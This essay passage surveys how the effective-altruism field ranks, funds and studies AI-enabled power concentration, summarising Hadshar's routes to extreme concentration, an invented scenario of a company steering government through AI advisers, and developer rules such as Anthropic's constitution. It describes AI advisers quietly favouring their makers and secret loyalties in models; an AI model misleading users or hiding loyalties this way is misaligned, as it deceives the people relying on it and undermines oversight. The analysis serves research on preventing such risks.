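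Automating an army means deciding in advance how it will respond to a constitutional crisis. If California declared independence illegally but with wide public support, human soldiers would each have to decide what to do, whereas machines would act on whatever their designers had already decided, perhaps years earlier and without considering this case.

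## How much attention power now gets from the field

80,000 Hours treated permanent tyranny as a secondary subject until April 2025, when it published a short profile based largely on *AI-Enabled Coups*, which came out that month. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the organisation's list of the world's most pressing problems, in which extreme power concentration came second, behind power-seeking AI systems.

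The 80,000 Hours rankings are a fair record of what effective altruists tell newcomers to do, but staff, grants and publications are better measures of what people actually do.

### From stable totalitarianism to power concentration

In September 2022, 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full-time on stable totalitarianism. Clare's 2024 profile still named nobody whose work focused entirely on it. The announcement of that profile, 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, called the problem an "emerging challenge", meaning one that could be extremely pressing but nobody yet understands well or knows how to solve. The problem's ranking rose quickly after that.

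| Date | Subject | Status | People at work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Stable totalitarianism | "Sometimes recommended" | Nobody full-time |
| 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | "Emerging challenge" | Nobody entirely |
| April to June 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs | Near the top of the list | No figure |
| October 2025 | Extreme power concentration | "Highest priority" | A few dozen, fewer of them full-time |
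| March 2026 | Extreme power concentration | Second on the list | "Only a handful" |
| July 2026 | Extreme power concentration | One of seven core problems | No figure |

According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), the new profile covered similar ground to the old one but concentrated on the scenarios that seemed most severe and urgent. It also included small groups that gain dangerous control without being totalitarian in the traditional sense, which a reader had pointed out in 2024 were missing from the old profile. 80,000 Hours added that extra work on power grabs might be even more valuable than extra work on AI takeover because so few people were doing it, but that the problem might prove less pressing once more people had studied it.

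The growth from nobody to a few dozen comes partly from a change of definition. Clare was looking for people who worked only on stable totalitarianism, whereas the later count covers anyone trying to reduce the risk that AI will concentrate power. Finnveden, who had co-written *AGI and lock-in* by 2022, might have counted then under the broader definition. The drop from "a few dozen" to "a handful" in March 2026 probably also reflects loose wording, since "a handful" refers only to power grabs.

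The higher ranking came with a narrower focus. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of human-level AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems. Tyranny became a priority as a possible effect of AI. A dictatorship that relied on ordinary police, or Caplan's world government that grows out of environmental treaties, would now get little attention from 80,000 Hours. This is roughly the habit the framing claim describes, although the new work does examine who would control the technology and what they would gain.

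The ranking also does not independently confirm the research. 80,000 Hours relies on advice from several groups, including Forethought, the institute where Davidson works. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the October 2025 profile, also works there and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. These are reasonable people to ask about a new subject, but their agreement is weak evidence of how persuasive outsiders would find the argument.

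By July 2026, the subject had also become routine on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which had filed 11 interviews under AI-enabled power grabs, all from the previous ten months. Episodes from that period are numbered 225 to 247, so the label covers nearly half of them. The label is a rough measure, because some of the 11 interviews are mainly about other things, such as China's AI industry or whether to regulate AI, and it leaves out an earlier interview with Davidson.

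### Hadshar's three routes

Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, asks how a small number of people could come to make all the important decisions about the future. She notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion. Power is still fairly spread out compared with what she fears. No country produces more than a quarter of the world's output. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of the world's $110 trillion output. That percentage overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes payments to suppliers, while output counts only the value each business adds.

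*AI-Enabled Coups* describes one route to extreme concentration of power, the power grab. Hadshar adds that a successful coup would not be enough by itself, because even the strongest government makes only some of the world's important decisions. The new rulers would have to extend their control, unless power were already very concentrated.

Economic forces could help concentrate power without a coup. Hadshar's examples include the intelligence curse and a country or company that "outgrows the world" by keeping the best AI to itself and growing faster than everyone else. If it started with half of the world's output and grew by 20 per cent a year while the rest grew by 5 per cent, it would have 99 per cent of the total after about 34 years. If its output doubled every year instead, it would take a little over seven years.

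Hadshar lists demanding conditions for this. The leading country would need to start with more than half of world output, over twice what any country has now. It would have to give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from leaking, and accept that factions at home might later copy its example. She also considers a race into space, where the first to arrive might claim vast resources and hold them indefinitely, but she is unsure whether arriving first would bring any lasting advantage.

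The route other writers had studied least is what she calls epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Companies and governments may hide what their AI can do. Events may move too fast to follow without the best AI systems. AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, even if nobody intended it. Someone with superior AI could also lobby each legislator with individually tailored arguments and offers.

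An invented story in the profile combines all three routes. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as people can. The government fears China and places all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, but the proposal fails after the council's models predict that it would cause economic collapse and citizens' own AI advisers tell them the merger serves the nation. By 2035, Apex's executives could openly seize control, but they have no need to because they already get the decisions they want.

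Almost every adviser in this story comes from one of two companies. If judges, journalists and legislators used AI from independent suppliers, Apex would find it much harder to hide its influence. Hadshar proposes widening access to the best systems and building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

### What would happen to elections

In a December 2025 interview, podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why citizens who had fought for the vote would let anyone take it away. Hadshar did not expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. She imagined parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer the best state payments to people without jobs, and voters would be getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believed.

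Qureshi also doubted that people would trust what an AI told them about its owners. Hadshar replied that people had learned to trust some of what they read on the internet, and that in a fast-moving world they might have no practical alternative. She worried less about the general public than about the sources that journalists and the Supreme Court would use. She conceded that if AI became blatantly unreliable, people might stop using it, so moderate bias could be more dangerous than extreme bias.

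Discussing how long such an order could last, Hadshar suggested that AI might let states make agreements that machines enforce forever, a possibility the earlier literature had mostly overlooked. Several powers could then divide the world's resources and promise never to interfere with one another. Caplan thought free neighbours were the main threat to a totalitarian regime, but such a treaty would make them much less of a threat. Hadshar is not sure the technology is possible, and each state would need a reason to give up its freedom to act, though a threat from a stronger state might be enough.

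### Disagreements among people who share the worry

In *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post announcing her profile, Hadshar describes several disputes among people who take the danger seriously. Some treat a human takeover and an AI takeover as separate risks. Others see little point in the distinction, because most scenarios would involve both kinds of power-seeking, or because the future would lose most of its value either way. Some worry only about one ruler or a very small group, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people holding unchecked power.

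Researchers also disagree about whether the greater danger comes from people who deliberately seize power or from economic incentives that favour a few. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure, some mainly fear the chief executive of an AI company and others a head of state. These disagreements matter for policy because government oversight that restrains a chief executive could empower a head of state, and taxes on automated labour would do little to stop either.

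The reasons for thinking the outcome bad are surprisingly unsettled. Hadshar says she is persuaded most by common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, which she calls "very woolly". A more definite argument is that a single dictator might have peculiar values and never reconsider them, so that most of what people could have valued would be lost. This argument gives most reason to worry about power grabs, since economic forces alone are unlikely to leave just one person in charge. Some people reply that any dictator would eventually think carefully about morality and arrive at the right answer, but that seems very optimistic.

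Readers of the post complained of other omissions. One said the profile did not consider a ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that less capable systems might already concentrate power dangerously, so a ban would have to come sooner. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp had similarly complained that the field neglected bans.

Another reader pointed to an argument by the writer Wei Dai about economies of scale. Organisations stop growing partly because many people are hard to coordinate, a problem that copies of one AI might not have. Hadshar doubted that growth would continue without limit, since a huge organisation made of identical systems might be less inventive and could fail everywhere at once. She also thought size would concentrate power only if one group had much better AI than the others.

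### Counting the academic literature

The best measure of what the field's academic literature covers is *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, including Luke Kemp. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that used the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

They then grouped the documents by the references they shared, a method called bibliographic coupling. A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it. If 100 documents in the set cite a book, it adds 1/100 to the link between any two of them, while a source that only two documents cite adds 1/2 to their link. Software sorted the linked documents into clusters, and the researchers read titles and abstracts to decide what each cluster was about. They dropped clusters that used the words in another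 sense, such as the risk an illness poses to one patient. After all the exclusions, 1,105 documents remained, a little under a third of the original set.

None of the ten clusters is about totalitarianism or concentrated power. They cover foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. The governance cluster sounds closest, but its most common subject is geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, and the cluster's share of the literature has shrunk since the 2000s. AI receives the most attention, with climate change a close second. The literature grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Roughly a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, which would be nearly 40 in 2023.

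Concentrated power does appear in places, in each case as a side effect of something else. Jehn and colleagues give a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example of an existential risk. In the transhumanism cluster, Rakić and Ćirković argue that any biological improvement of people's morals must be voluntary, to avoid totalitarianism. In the climate cluster, McLaren and Corry fear that governments could use a climate emergency to justify harsh treatment of protesters and migrants. Foa and Welzel, writing about COVID-19, find that a large threat makes people more open to authority.

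The absence of a cluster is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Scholars have studied nuclear war for decades, yet it has no cluster either. Most of that research does not cite the same works as existential-risk research or use its vocabulary, and studies of dictatorship could be missing for the same reason. The method also counts documents, not passages, so Bostrom's entries on tyranny in 2002 are not reflected in the cluster names. The search also predates the work of 2025, much of which appeared as reports and forum posts that a scholarly catalogue may not include. The study does show that by mid-2024 academic work in the field had not formed a connected body of research on permanent tyranny.

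The counts also support part of what Cremer and Kemp said about who does the research. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 per cent of the publications, and about 75 per cent of authors are men, including all of the ten most prolific.

### Staff and grants

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. If the "few dozen" people working on power concentration number 36, there is about one of them for every 28 on alignment and control. The gap is a little smaller in practice, because some work, such as audits for hidden goals, serves both purposes.

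Money is harder to compare because few funders publish totals by subject. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though she said more was available privately. The sum matches that of a Future of Life Institute programme with a deadline of 15 September 2024, according to Northwestern University's notice *How to Mitigate AI-Driven Power Concentration*. One grant went to a system that would let data owners keep control of their data and charge for each query an AI makes. Another paid for a review of mass surveillance laws to identify the most likely paths to concentrated power and weak points in present safeguards.

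A single round of the AI Safety Fund gave 11 recipients more than $5 million for projects on AI agents, biological and computer security, and artificial media, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is an industry body that leading AI developers set up. That round was larger than the only public programme on power concentration, which is worth $4 million. The programme's budget is also less than 1 per cent of the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute reportedly received for work on existential risk from AI.

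A staff member at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, commented on *New 80k problem profile* that the danger seemed at least as great as AI takeover, and invited applications for career-change funding from people with plans. The staff member hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027, but expected the first 50 or so to struggle because nobody had yet defined the problem well. The comment included no budget.

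These grants are weak evidence against the complicity claim. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* included support for a project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments, so at least one major funder pays for work that could embarrass the industry. But a few small grants cannot show whether donors discourage other questions.

This leaves out people who defend democracy for other reasons. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2024 that think tanks and institutes spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions. It also considered counting part of NATO's military spending, almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, since an expansionist totalitarian state would threaten every member. But Clare thought hardly any of these organizations were considering a technological breakthrough that could make conquest easy and tyranny permanent.

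### What AI developers promise

Two leading developers have written rules about concentrated power. OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter creates no outside body to decide when a concentration is undue.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company's chatbot should think and behave, is more specific. The January 2026 version tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past usurpers needed, and asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the document forbids absolutely.

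This closely matches what Davidson and his co-authors recommended in 2025, and it puts the check inside the AI that would otherwise remove it. But the protection depends on how well the training works, and the company can rewrite the document. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, while specialised models can follow other rules. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* had called on developers to publish such rules so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. It also recommended that developers monitor how their own staff use AI and restrict "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. Publishing rules for the general-access models gives outsiders little information about who can use the others.

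### The case against more attention

Hadshar accepts that power may stay distributed without special effort, because AI may improve less than she fears, competitors may keep up with the leader, and existing laws may work. She cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The forecast for the full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116, with about a 20 per cent chance before 2050. The later date matters more for the economic route, in which people lose their leverage only once machines have actually replaced them. It is less reassuring about coups, because a plotter needs only machines that are capable enough.

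Concentration could also reduce other dangers. A single AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons. Hadshar answers that regulation, treaties and technical work could lower the same risks. She adds that the race to become the only developer might make everyone more reckless in the meantime, and she leaves open whether concentration would raise or lower other risks overall.

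Even people who accept the danger may doubt that they can do anything about it. 80,000 Hours noted in 2024 that most of its readers could not influence the wars, resistance movements or deaths of dictators that ended past regimes. Hadshar is more hopeful because almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a tiny group took control. But they may still fail to act together. She told Qureshi that powerful people already act strategically, and that she would not bet on everyone suddenly becoming sensible.

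The most practical objection is that the remedies could backfire. Publicity might give ideas to people who want power, or set off a race between groups to seize it first. A safeguard against one potential tyrant may also strengthen another. Suppose a well-meaning company secretly built in a way to switch off its AI if a government used it to seize power. An audit for secret loyalties would find and remove that protection too. Better coordination tools would help plotters as well as their opponents.

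Hadshar takes this seriously enough to advise most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, which is unusual advice for a "highest priority" problem. She recommends measures that plotters would find hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, over detailed accounts of how to take control. She also prefers the term "power concentration" to "power grabs" because it sounds less hostile. The profile's change of title between April and October 2025 fits that preference, though the profile also became broader.

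Finally, some people think the powerful would share. Hadshar mentions that AI might make even politically powerless people richer than anyone is today. Hadshar also mentions, as Bostrom did in 2019, that secure rulers would have less reason to be brutal. A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* considers this kind of argument decisive. The commenter reasons that most people gain less and less from each additional luxury, so someone who owned the resources of whole galaxies would have almost all of them left over after meeting their own wants, and even weak concern for others would determine how they used the rest.

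The amount of economic growth matters a great deal. If AI made the world economy ten times larger and its owners gave away 1 per cent, each of 8 billion people would get about $1,400 a year. That is just under $4 a day, not far above the $3 a day that Hadshar uses to describe poverty now. If the economy grew a thousandfold, the same 1 per cent would give each person about $137,500 a year. But the argument depends on rulers having ordinary desires, unlike the sadists and fanatics whom Althaus feared.
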